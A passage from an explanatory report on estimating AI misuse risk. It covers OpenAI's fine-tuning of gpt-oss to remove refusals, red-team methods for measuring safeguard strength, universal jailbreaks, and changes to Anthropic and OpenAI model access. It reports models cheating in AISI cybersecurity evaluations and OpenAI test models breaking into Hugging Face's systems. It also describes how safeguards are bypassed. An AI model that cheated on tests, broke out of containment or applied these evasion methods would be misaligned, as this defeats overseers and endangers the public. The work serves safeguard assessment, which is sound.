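| Stolen weights | Everything | The thief, and anyone he gives a copy, if they have the computing power and skill |
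| Open weights | Everything | Anyone with the computing power and skill |

A misuser of a hosted model can still look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Fine-tuning services give a misuser more ways to get past them. Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers evaded these services' screening, and noted in early 2025 that Google let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models with no restriction on the training data. Theft can be even worse if the developer keeps a helpful-only version for testing, because a thief who takes that copy has no refusals to remove.

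When a model's weights are open, far more people can use a fine-tuned version than can make one. One skilled person can publish an altered version for others to download, and may mean no harm. METR (2025) gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains a model for its own work and then releases the new weights. An assessor who assumes that each misuser must do their own fine-tuning will set p₁ too low for people who can't fine-tune a model themselves.

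### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it. Wallace and colleagues, who did the work, assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. For the test, OpenAI trained gpt-oss with its own best reinforcement learning methods, in which a model tries many answers and training reinforces those that score well.

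The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without much loss of ability. To improve its biology skills, they trained it on specialist material and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

The argument for release rested on comparing gpt-oss with o3 and with three open models that anyone could already download. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged that o3 was below this level, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that was weaker than o3 should be below it too. For the biology tests, the team used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent what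 a misuser might get by jailbreaking a hosted model. The open models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On further tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model had never refused, even before that training, and most of its failures were general problems, such as managing time badly or stopping too early. Neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

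Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models but would not advance them much. They say this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The tests could have underestimated what gpt-oss can do, because the training sets were small and the scaffolds simple. The researchers also did not restore the hazardous biology data that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, although a determined attacker might. They had some evidence that restoring it would not help much, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology training data had not been cut in the same way.

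The comparison with other open models probably overstates the gap between OpenAI's model and DeepSeek's, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own. The same fine-tuning might also have improved DeepSeek's model. A developer deciding whether to release weights has reason to care about both what its model can do and how much that adds to existing open models, since several releases that each add a little can together add a lot.

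### What METR asked OpenAI to change

OpenAI asked METR and other outside reviewers to comment on the method before the release. METR read an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini. OpenAI limited the review to improvements in elicitation and testing that it could make within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether to release the weights, and it carried out the fine-tuning itself.

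METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on this one, so ProtocolQA results seemed likely to determine whether a model counted as High. A weak attempt to elicit that skill could therefore have produced false reassurance.

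OpenAI fixed errors in ProtocolQA that had made scores too high and reran all the models. It also added training material in which the model had to find deliberate mistakes in protocols. In response to other requests, it described the assumed attacker, showed how scores on one test changed with more computing power, and gave results for a version of the model with only the refusals removed. Those results show how much of the improvement came from compliance and how much from added skill.

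METR was less satisfied with OpenAI's answer about the High threshold. METR had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement. It later said that it has internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, set in advance, but it has not shared them with METR. This leaves a gap in the argument for release, because outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests but not how far o3 was from the High threshold.

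OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR's table adds up to eight. The request for clear criteria may explain the difference, since METR counts it as only partly met. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says its conclusions did not change, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the early draft and the published paper. Readers therefore have to trust METR's account of some of what the review achieved.

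### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues want developers to report results for both the helpful-only and the safeguarded version, because neither score is enough alone. They consider four combinations of ability and refusal. If a model lacks the dangerous ability and refuses dangerous requests, the developer can probably release it in any form, provided the elicitation was good. If it lacks the ability but complies readily, releasing it may still be safe, but the developer has learned that its safeguards would fail on a stronger model. If it has the ability and refuses reliably, it may be suitable for hosted access, but the developer should protect its weights from theft and be very careful about offering fine-tuning. If it has the ability and complies, the developer needs better safeguards before any release.

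Bowen and colleagues surveyed company practice in early 2025 and found that few developers reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for its o1 model. Google had published results only for the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic had tested low-refusal versions of its models but had not reported results for the safeguarded ones. Meta publicly described its chemical and biological testing of Llama 3.1 in a single sentence and did not specify which version it had tested. DeepSeek and Alibaba reported almost nothing. Outside assessors, including METR and the UK institute, had mostly tested safeguarded versions, although the UK and US institutes have since had access to versions with reduced safeguards.

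Publishing both results could help misusers choose which model to attack if the results describe dangerous abilities in detail. Bowen and colleagues accept that some details may have to stay secret. They suggest that developers at least say publicly whether a model crossed a stated threshold, and give the full methods and results to government institutes. The gpt-oss case suggests that developers should also publish the threshold itself.

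### A laboratory trial with novices

Test scores do not directly measure uplift, because a person has to understand the model's advice and carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public attempt to measure uplift in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked through harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

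Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though a gap that size could be due to chance. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people succeeded with AI than without it, which suggests that AI helped people get started and make progress even when they did not finish.

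The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder, and so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis, which pooled all five tasks, estimated that participants with AI completed the central sequence at 1.32 times the rate of those without it, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% succeeded without AI, this is an uplift of about 2 percentage points, with a range from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 9. The trial therefore doesn't justify entering zero in the formula.

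The developers' safety classifiers were off during the trial, so they can't explain the weak result. This makes the trial more useful for estimating what novices could do without safeguards than one on the public products would have been. But the models may have kept their trained refusals, as GPT-5.5 did in SecureBio's tests. Those refusals may have had little effect here, since each task was harmless in itself. The result can't be used to estimate how often the models would have helped someone who openly asked for something dangerous.

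Weak elicitation is a more likely explanation. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI access never uploaded an image to the model. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a novice could not easily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so using it more without more skill may not have helped.

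Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They tested novices using models from mid-2025, and a trained biologist with a newer model might gain much more. The researchers also supplied a working laboratory and all the materials. A real misuser would have to find these, which would make overall success less likely with or without AI.

### Matching the test to the misuser

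Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, but an assessor can also overestimate the risk by assuming an attacker has more resources than real attackers do. Few fraudsters have a million dollars to spend on computing or access to OpenAI's training methods. Attacking a simulated network with no defenders is also easier than most real attacks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has warned that using the same tasks for elicitation and the final test inflates scores, so it keeps the two sets separate. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations. Cheating can make a failed attempt look like a success.

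The invented fraud example from earlier, with 100 people a year, $10 million per success and $20 million of extra harm, shows how large these errors can be. Suppose 80 of the 100 are casual offenders, whose chance of success rises from 0.5% to 1%, and 20 are skilled offenders, whose chance rises from 3% to 11%. The average chance still rises from 1% to 3%. The casual offenders account for $4 million of the extra harm and the skilled ones for $16 million.

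If the assessor tests the model only with experts and applies their uplift of 8 percentage points to all 100 people, the estimate is $80 million, four times too high. If the assessor tests it only with untrained volunteers and applies their uplift of half a percentage point to everyone, the estimate is $5 million, a quarter of the true figure. Even if both tests were sound, the estimates would be wrong because the assessor applied one group's result to people outside that group.

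The AI Security Institute fits each test to the type of misuser it represents. For an inexperienced misuser, testers can use prompts taken from real novices. For a well-funded group, they can spend more on elicitation, including fine-tuning if the group would have access to the weights. An assessor who does not know how many misusers there are of each type can still report the uplift for each, along with the skill, budget and form of access the test assumed.

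## Measuring how much the safeguards reduce misuse

A developer's statement that it has protected a model gives an assessor no number to work with. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, for example, says the company has adopted tailored safeguards to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". To use a claim like this, the assessor has to estimate how far the safeguards lower p₁, a misuser's chance of success with the model.

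One method, from the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues that AISI staff helped write in 2025, treats safeguards as adding to the time misusers must spend. It applies to models that would be dangerous without safeguards. For weaker models, a developer can make what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls an inability safety case, which argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause significant harm.

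### The requests and the red team

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of causing the harm, in roughly the proportions a real misuser would need. If some requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute milder ones, as long as it shows that it trains the safeguards to refuse the substitutes as thoroughly as the originals. The staff who build the safeguards should not see the requests, because they might tune the filters to the test.

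The developer then pays a red team, a group of people who try to get the model to fulfil the requests despite the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues suggest using both contractors and members of the public. The contractors receive a wage and a bonus for success, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. Members of the public take part through a bounty programme and earn money only for requests they fulfil. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer, since a weak attack makes the product more likely to launch.

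The misuser in this safety case is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Red-teamers should be more skilled than the novice and have at least the same money, tools and information about the safeguards. They may take the requests in any order and submit an answer every five minutes. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the helpful-only model would give. Red-teamers see their scores, which makes their task easier than a novice's, because a novice often can't tell whether an answer is right.

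### From hours to a chance of success

For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. The developer combines these plots into one effort curve, extends it beyond the length of the test, and uses it to estimate E(r), the total time a misuser would need to spend evading safeguards to get r requests fulfilled. People differ in skill, so E(r) is a probability distribution over times, but a single typical value is enough to show how the calculation works.

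Let Q be the number of requests a misuser would make per week with the helpful-only model. Fulfilling r requests then takes r/Q weeks without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) weeks with them. Clymer and colleagues assume that the misuser has the same chance of success at either point:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_helpful-only(r/Q)

In the invented fraud example, suppose half of the 100 fraudsters give up after three weeks and half after nine. With the helpful-only model, each one's chance of success is 1% after one week of work, 2% after three and 4% after nine. A fraudster makes 20 requests a week, and the red team's results imply that evading the safeguards adds two weeks for every 20 requests. Sixty requests therefore take three weeks without safeguards and nine weeks with them, so a fraudster who persists for nine weeks against the safeguards gets only as far as he would have got in three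 weeks without them.

| Fraudsters | Chance with no model | Chance with helpful-only model | Chance with safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 who persist for three weeks | 0.5% | 2% | 1% |
| 50 who persist for nine weeks | 1.5% | 4% | 2% |
| Average | 1% | 3% | 1.5% |

These averages are the ones used earlier, at which the safeguards cut the extra harm from $20 million a year to $5 million.

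The equation assumes that safeguards only slow misusers down, without changing what they ask for or in what order. If evasion takes very long, the equation can also wrongly imply that the model makes misusers less successful than they would be without it. In practice they would stop using the model, so the assessor should never let the estimated chance of success fall below the unaided chance.

### Bans and newly found weaknesses

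In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when their accounts would have been banned and adds a penalty to their time for each ban, instead of actually banning the accounts. Real bans would force red-teamers to spend much of the test opening new accounts, which would make the results erratic. To set the penalty, a second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team cannot try. If replacing an account takes three days and fulfilling 60 requests would typically lead to four bans, the developer adds 12 days to E(60).

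The developer in the example also updates its models every 24 hours to block newly discovered evasion methods. A red-teamer who found a method that worked on every request could fulfil the whole set before the next update. During the test, the developer therefore updates after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Clymer and colleagues justify this with the expert judgement that a novice who gets three answers in a day would gain nothing more from extra answers that day. If that judgement is wrong, the test will overstate the protection, because a misuser of the real product can keep using a method for up to 24 hours before an update. An assessor should ask for the evidence behind the figure of three.

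If red-teamers rarely find a weakness, there will be few chances to see how well the updates work. In that case, the developer can make several variations of one successful method and give each to a different red-teamer, which yields more cases.

### How long the developer has to respond

Safeguards that work at launch may fail later, so Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden failure. In the simulation, misuse attempts start at random times and progress at the slow rate that the safeguards allow. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak (a single method that gets the model to answer any request as if it had no safeguards) becomes available. From then on, every attempt already under way progresses at the rate for the helpful-only model.

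In their illustration, the risk rises above the developer's threshold three months after the universal jailbreak appears. The developer has promised to respond within one month, by improving the safeguards or restricting access, so it has two months to spare. The risk takes time to rise because large-scale harm of the kind they consider requires weeks or months of work. A one-month response would be too slow if someone could do the harm in a few days, a problem they leave open.

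The inputs are only examples, and the paper describes the one-month response time as arbitrary. The paper is also inconsistent about when the month begins. A footnote includes the time the developer needs to notice the problem, while the main claim counts from when the developer identifies it. If the month starts at identification, a developer that took more than two months to notice the problem would respond too late. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak attracts no new misusers. Modelling adaptive attackers would mean dropping that assumption.

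### AISI's five principles

The safety case follows a more general procedure set out in AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025. *Principles* asks developers first to state what the safeguards must achieve, against whom and under what assumptions, and then to list the safeguards they plan to use. Some safeguards stop a user from getting harmful help, others keep misusers off the system, and others keep these defences working over time. The list does not include protection against theft of the weights.

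Next the developer gathers evidence, for example from red-teaming, and has third parties produce some of it or check it. The developer also plans regular reassessments. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient and writes a justification that outsiders can review.

AISI's example requirement is that safeguards "must prevent" users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. Nobody could show that a safeguard literally meets this requirement. A testable version would specify a type of misuser and how much effort they must need, such as "a novice with $30,000 must need at least six weeks of evasion to fulfil 60 requests". The figures can come from the effort curve, and the threshold for acceptable harm determines how many weeks to require.

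### What developers have published

Some of the most useful published figures are for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports how often a random sample of red-teamers' prompts succeeded against versions of a model with different defences. About 16% succeeded against the helpful-only model and 14% against a model trained to refuse. An input filter reduced the success rate to 2%, and filters on both inputs and outputs reduced it to 0.5%.

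Only 16% of the prompts worked against a model with no safety training, so that is the right baseline for the 0.5%. Against that baseline, the full set of defences stopped about 97% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. But a success rate per prompt doesn't show how much effort misuse would take. If each prompt had an independent 0.5% chance, someone who sent 200 would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and bans might stop a person long before the 200th, so an assessor needs to know what one person achieved over many hours.

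Filters also block harmless requests. An improved version of Anthropic's system had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74% on ordinary Claude.ai traffic. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, it would wrongly block about 17,400. This version also did better against the sampled attacks, but red-teamers had not specifically targeted it. Assessors should ask for the false-alarm rate alongside the success rate, since a developer can usually make a filter catch more attacks by letting it block more harmless requests. A high false-alarm rate also makes it more likely that the developer will later loosen the filter.

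*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four such systems using measures closer to effort. Its researchers counted the serious weaknesses found per thousand red-team queries and the average hours needed to find one. They counted only queries from people whose requests the filters had refused more than 5% of the time, because other participants in the bounty programme might have been using their access for other work, and including their queries would have made the system look harder to break. They also measured refusals in each system's first week of use, and report that the production version was the most robust of the four, with an acceptable refusal rate.

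The safety documentation for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, released in April 2026, reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, and says the final version blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak that its other outside red-teamers had found and OpenAI had verified. It reports a similar result for biology.

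Safeguards must block every known method of bypassing them, but doing so is only weak evidence that they will block methods nobody has found yet. Bowen and colleagues point out that tests with safeguards on give only a lower bound on the harm a misuser could do. Clymer and colleagues aim for an upper bound by assuming that red-teamers are better at bypassing safeguards than the novices they represent. Whether that assumption holds depends on how many other people are looking for weaknesses and whether they share what they find.

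OpenAI has also invited selected researchers to look for a single method that defeats every one of a set of biology challenges on GPT-5.5. The result of such a programme is informative only if the developer reports how many people took part and how long they tried. Three skilled people failing over a weekend would be much weaker evidence that the safeguards are robust than three hundred failing over two months.

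### Layers that fail together

Developers usually combine trained refusals with several filters. Testing each layer separately and multiplying the miss rates gives the correct overall rate only if the layers fail independently, so that an attack that gets past the first is no more likely than any other to get past the second. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through.

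Suppose instead that a tenth of attacks come from skilled people, and that each layer misses 70% of those and one in thirty of the rest. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but the share of attacks that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.7³ + 0.9 × (1/30)³, or about 3.4%. Multiplying the three overall miss rates gives 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of 34. The layers could share other weaknesses too, for example if the developer trained them on similar data or if they all fail to detect the same kind of disguised request.

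The correct calculation is to multiply the first layer's miss rate by the second layer's miss rate on attacks that got past the first, and so on. Anthropic tested combinations of defences, so part of this calculation can be done with its figures. Adding the output filter cut the attack success rate from 2% to 0.5%, so for these prompts it stopped about three-quarters of the attacks the other defences had missed. OpenAI likewise reports that experts could get past GPT-5.5's trained refusals in biology, but a separate classifier caught the most serious cases.

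Clymer and colleagues avoid much of the problem by how they handle bans. They run a separate test of how long it takes to replace a banned account, but count the bans during the main test. A red-teamer whose method escapes detection therefore avoids both the filters and the time penalty, as a misuser would. When assessors can't test the layers together, they can use the miss rate of the best single layer as a cautious upper limit on the combined miss rate, since an attack has to get past that layer whatever the others do. Reviewers can also check the design for a shared point of failure, and the Frontier Model Forum lists this check among the purposes of an outside review.

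### A method that works on every request, and its spread

A universal jailbreak changes the shape of the effort curve. In the fraud example, evading the safeguards took two weeks for every 20 requests, however many the fraudster made. If he could instead find a universal method in one week, he would need no more time for evasion after that. Someone willing to persist for nine weeks would then have eight weeks of unrestricted use. Average effort per request doesn't show this difference. If six hours of work unlocks 60 requests, the average is six minutes per request, but the first request takes six hours and the other 59 take almost no extra work.

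If the finder publishes the method, other people don't have to spend even the first six hours. Suppose a third of the fraudsters learn a published method that the developer has not yet blocked. Their average chance of success across the whole group rises from 1.5% to 2%, and the extra harm doubles from $5 million to $10 million a year. Once all the fraudsters have the method, the extra harm returns to the helpful-only figure of $20 million a year.

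A red team is also much smaller than the public. If one person in a thousand would find a universal method after a month of trying, a team of 20 has about a 2% chance of including such a person, while a group of 5,000 users has a more than 99% chance. A hobbyist who finds the method and posts it online can do as much damage as a criminal. Automation may also make the search easier. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

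An estimate of safeguard strength therefore needs a date, and preferably an expiry date. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing throughout deployment, with red-teamers searching the internet for new methods and buying them where a novice could. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the result as a continuous signal of risk, which the developer can respond to by improving the safeguards or changing how it offers the model. An external assessor who leaves after launch won't see this signal unless the developer agrees to share it.

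### How red-teamers differ from misusers

Red-teamers are usually good at getting past filters but may know little about fraud or biology, and many misusers will have the opposite skills. Red-teamers also work under a contract, within the law and for a limited time. A criminal may have fewer scruples and more patience, though he risks arrest if he draws attention to himself. Some of these differences lead red-teaming to overestimate the risk and others lead it to underestimate the risk, so using an expert red team does not guarantee a cautious estimate.

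A red-teamer also gets full credit for eliciting an accurate answer that a novice might be unable to use. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety testing relies too heavily on red-teaming and fixed test sets, and should focus on measuring uplift. For safeguards, this could mean a trial in which three groups of novices attempt harmless tasks, one with the safeguarded model, one with the helpful-only model and one with no model. Such a trial would measure p₁ directly, but would need many more participants than a red team. It would also probably miss rare universal methods, so it could not replace red-teaming.

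### Checking that the tested safeguards are the deployed ones

The public may receive a different configuration from the one the assessor tested. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards and OpenAI changed them, AISI could not verify the final configuration. OpenAI attributes this to a configuration issue in the version it gave AISI, while The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* places the issue in the deployed version. An issue in the deployed version might weaken the public product's safeguards, whereas one in the test version leaves their strength unknown. OpenAI's account is more direct, but on either account no outsider had confirmed that the changes worked.

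Safeguards can also differ between products that run the same model. OpenAI says that its thresholds and practices for acting against suspicious accounts vary by product. If a business that builds on its API attaches an identifier to each of its own users, OpenAI can more easily act against one person without cutting off the whole business. Customers who verify their identity through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme get a version with fewer restrictions. A test of the ordinary chatbot would therefore not show how well OpenAI can stop misuse through the API or the Trusted Access programme.

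Sometimes a developer can reasonably apply one result to two products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as good evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computing power for each answer. It reports separate tests where the company thinks the extra computing power could matter. An assessor who accepts this should still check that the same filters run on both products.

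Documents alone can't show how much the safeguards reduce misuse. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that documents describe the intended design, which may differ from the system in operation, and that a review covers only one moment. Before testing, the assessor can ask the developer for a written record of the model version, the filter versions and their thresholds, and the products that will use them. After launch, the assessor can ask for an updated record and an explanation of every difference.

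The assessor can then send a fixed set of requests through ordinary customer accounts in each product and compare the results with the original test. The developer needs to permit this in advance, but should not know which accounts the assessor is using or what the requests are. A clear fall in the share of blocked requests would show that something had changed, but finding no fall would be less conclusive. If the deployed filter blocks all of 100 requests, its true miss rate could still be nearly 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate above 0.5% would take about 600 requests with no misses.

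Such a check may catch a missing filter or a changed threshold, but it can't show whether anyone reviews flagged accounts or whether banned users can return. To assess those safeguards, the assessor needs logs, staffing records or a test account that breaks the rules seriously enough to be banned.

### Credit for safeguards that are only promised

Before a launch, many of the safeguards are still plans. The developer may be finishing a filter or hiring reviewers for flagged accounts. It may also have made general promises in a published safety framework, a company policy for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines twelve of these policies against 65 criteria to find out what they commit each company to do. An assessor needs to ask the same about each promise, because one like "We will monitor for misuse" commits the developer to very little.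 If the developer instead promises to put a named filter on every product by a certain date, an outsider can check whether it did.

One view is that an assessor should credit only safeguards that someone outside the developer has verified. A promised filter may arrive late, work badly, or never appear. If the assessor lowers the risk estimate anyway, the developer benefits from a filter it hasn't built. This rule also gives developers a reason to allow testing early. On this view, AISI's six-hour jailbreak remains the last independent result for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, and OpenAI's later changes should not lower the risk estimate until an outsider tests them.

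The opposing view is that giving no credit produces estimates the assessor does not believe. OpenAI did change its safeguards, and its own tests are some evidence that the changes helped. A strict rule would also give a developer with a nearly finished filter and a good record the same estimate as one with no plans. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations can amount to "crying wolf", and readers who see too many inflated estimates may start to ignore them. The assessor could instead give a promised safeguard partial credit, based on how likely it is to be in place and how well it will probably work.

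In the fraud example, the safeguards would prevent $15 million of the $20 million in extra harm. Suppose the assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that the safeguards will be running at launch and that, if they are, they are equally likely to prevent the full $15 million or only half of it. The expected reduction is 0.8 × (0.5 × $15 million + 0.5 × $7.5 million), or $9 million, which leaves $11 million of extra harm. The estimate would be $20 million under the strict rule and $5 million with full credit.

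The discounted figure is a weighted estimate, so on its own it doesn't show how much the harm depends on the developer. The harm will be $5 million, $12.5 million or $20 million, depending on whether the filters are running and how well they work.

The strict rule is therefore better for the conditional estimate of the product as it stands, and the discount belongs in the weighted estimate. The assessor can report $20 million for the product with the safeguards verified so far, and $5 million for the same product if the promised filters are running on every route to the model and pass an outside test. The assessor then reports the 80% as a separate forecast, with a deadline for the filters. If the developer misses the deadline, the assessor lowers the forecast, and the developer loses the credit it received for the promise.

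## Treating release as a variable

A developer can change who has access to a model, and in what form, long after an assessor has finished testing it. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one model under two names with different safeguards, withdrew both versions from all customers three days later, and began restoring them at the end of the month on different terms. By August it had loosened one of the filters. An assessor who published a single risk figure for that model in June would have needed to specify which week the figure applied to.

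For each form of access the developer might choose, the assessor needs to know which safeguards still work, who can reach the model, and whether the developer could reverse that choice.

| Form of access | Safeguards that remain | Who can reach the model | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Whatever the developer applies to its own staff | Employees, contractors and intruders | Yes |
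| Vetted users | Most, with some filters lifted on purpose | Staff of approved organizations, and anyone they let in | Yes, except for what users have already learned |
| Public hosted access | All | Anyone with an account | Yes, with the same exception |
| Fine-tuning service | Filters and monitoring, if the developer applies them to tuned versions | Customers with suitable training data | Yes, while the tuned weights stay on its servers |
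| Open weights | Trained refusals, until somebody removes them | Anyone who can run a copy or use someone else's | No |
| Stolen weights | Trained refusals, if the stolen version had any | The thief, and anyone he gives a copy | No |

### Internal use and vetted users

Keeping a model inside the company does not eliminate the risk. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has since deactivated, played a key role, and that OpenAI did not know about the hack until a week later. This was a failure to contain a test, not misuse, but a dishonest employee or an intruder might also have had days to work before anyone noticed.

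When a developer limits access to vetted organizations, the assessor has to count the people who can use the model as well as the organizations. Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies because of its skill at finding software flaws. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, cites a Bloomberg report that members of a private chat group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They had reportedly not used it for attacks. A security executive told the reporter that thousands of people probably had access through the 40 companies and that this made a leak nearly inevitable.

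As a hypothetical example, if 2,000 people have access to a model and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of misusing it or letting in somebody who does, the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 86%. The developer can close the accounts afterwards, but it can't take back a list of software flaws that somebody has already copied.

### Fable and Mythos: one model with several sets of safeguards

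Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, share an underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public. When its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity filters and limited access to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It also planned a version for selected biologists that would keep the cybersecurity filters and drop the biology ones.

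Assessors therefore need at least three conditional estimates for this one model, each broken down by type of misuse. A biologist in the access programme would face fewer filters than the public when asking about viruses, but the same filters when asking for help breaking into a bank.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 also affects the estimate. A blocked user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, so even if the filter works perfectly, his chance of success is the same as if he had used that model from the start, which may be higher than his chance with no AI model. By August, the biology filter was passing requests to the newer Opus 5, so the help available to a blocked user could have changed even though Fable 5 had not.

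Some of Fable 5's safeguards were invisible to users. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes Anthropic as saying that it would not tell users or switch them to another model when it limited Fable 5's effectiveness for developing competing models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company backed down the day after launch, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". These limits were not aimed at criminals, but a tester who ran into them would have recorded a poor score without knowing that a safeguard had caused it. Assessors should ask for a written list of all safeguards, including those users cannot see.

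### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June the US government placed both models under export controls, which required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

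The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with an extra classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of US organizations.

A developer can evidently withdraw a hosted model very quickly, which is impossible with open weights. But in this case Anthropic could only withdraw the model from everyone. It could not have limited access to US citizens in June. Before estimating the risk of "access for US citizens only", an assessor should therefore check whether the developer can tell who is a US citizen.

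Governments can also change the configuration. When the export controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. A forecast of who will have access to a model now has to cover what governments may do.

### Limits on Astra's cybersecurity functions

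OpenAI restricted part of GPT-6 Astra without giving that part a separate name. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that OpenAI would give advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers and then to members of its programme for defenders.

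The National CIO Review also reports OpenAI's tests of attempts to get past the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by about four-fifths. The risk may have fallen by less, because Astra is more capable and may give more help each time a request gets through.

The public version also behaves differently from product to product. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when the safeguards flag an action in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review it, while in the API the task stops. OpenAI intends the safeguards to restrain both malicious users and a model that exceeds its instructions. User review can catch a model that has strayed from its task, but it won't stop a user who wants the attack. The assessor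 should find out which flagged actions a user can approve before applying the same estimate to ChatGPT, Codex and the API.

### Releases that nobody can reverse

Access to models ranges from internal use only to unrestricted downloads, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the critical boundary where the weights become public and the developer loses control of the copies.

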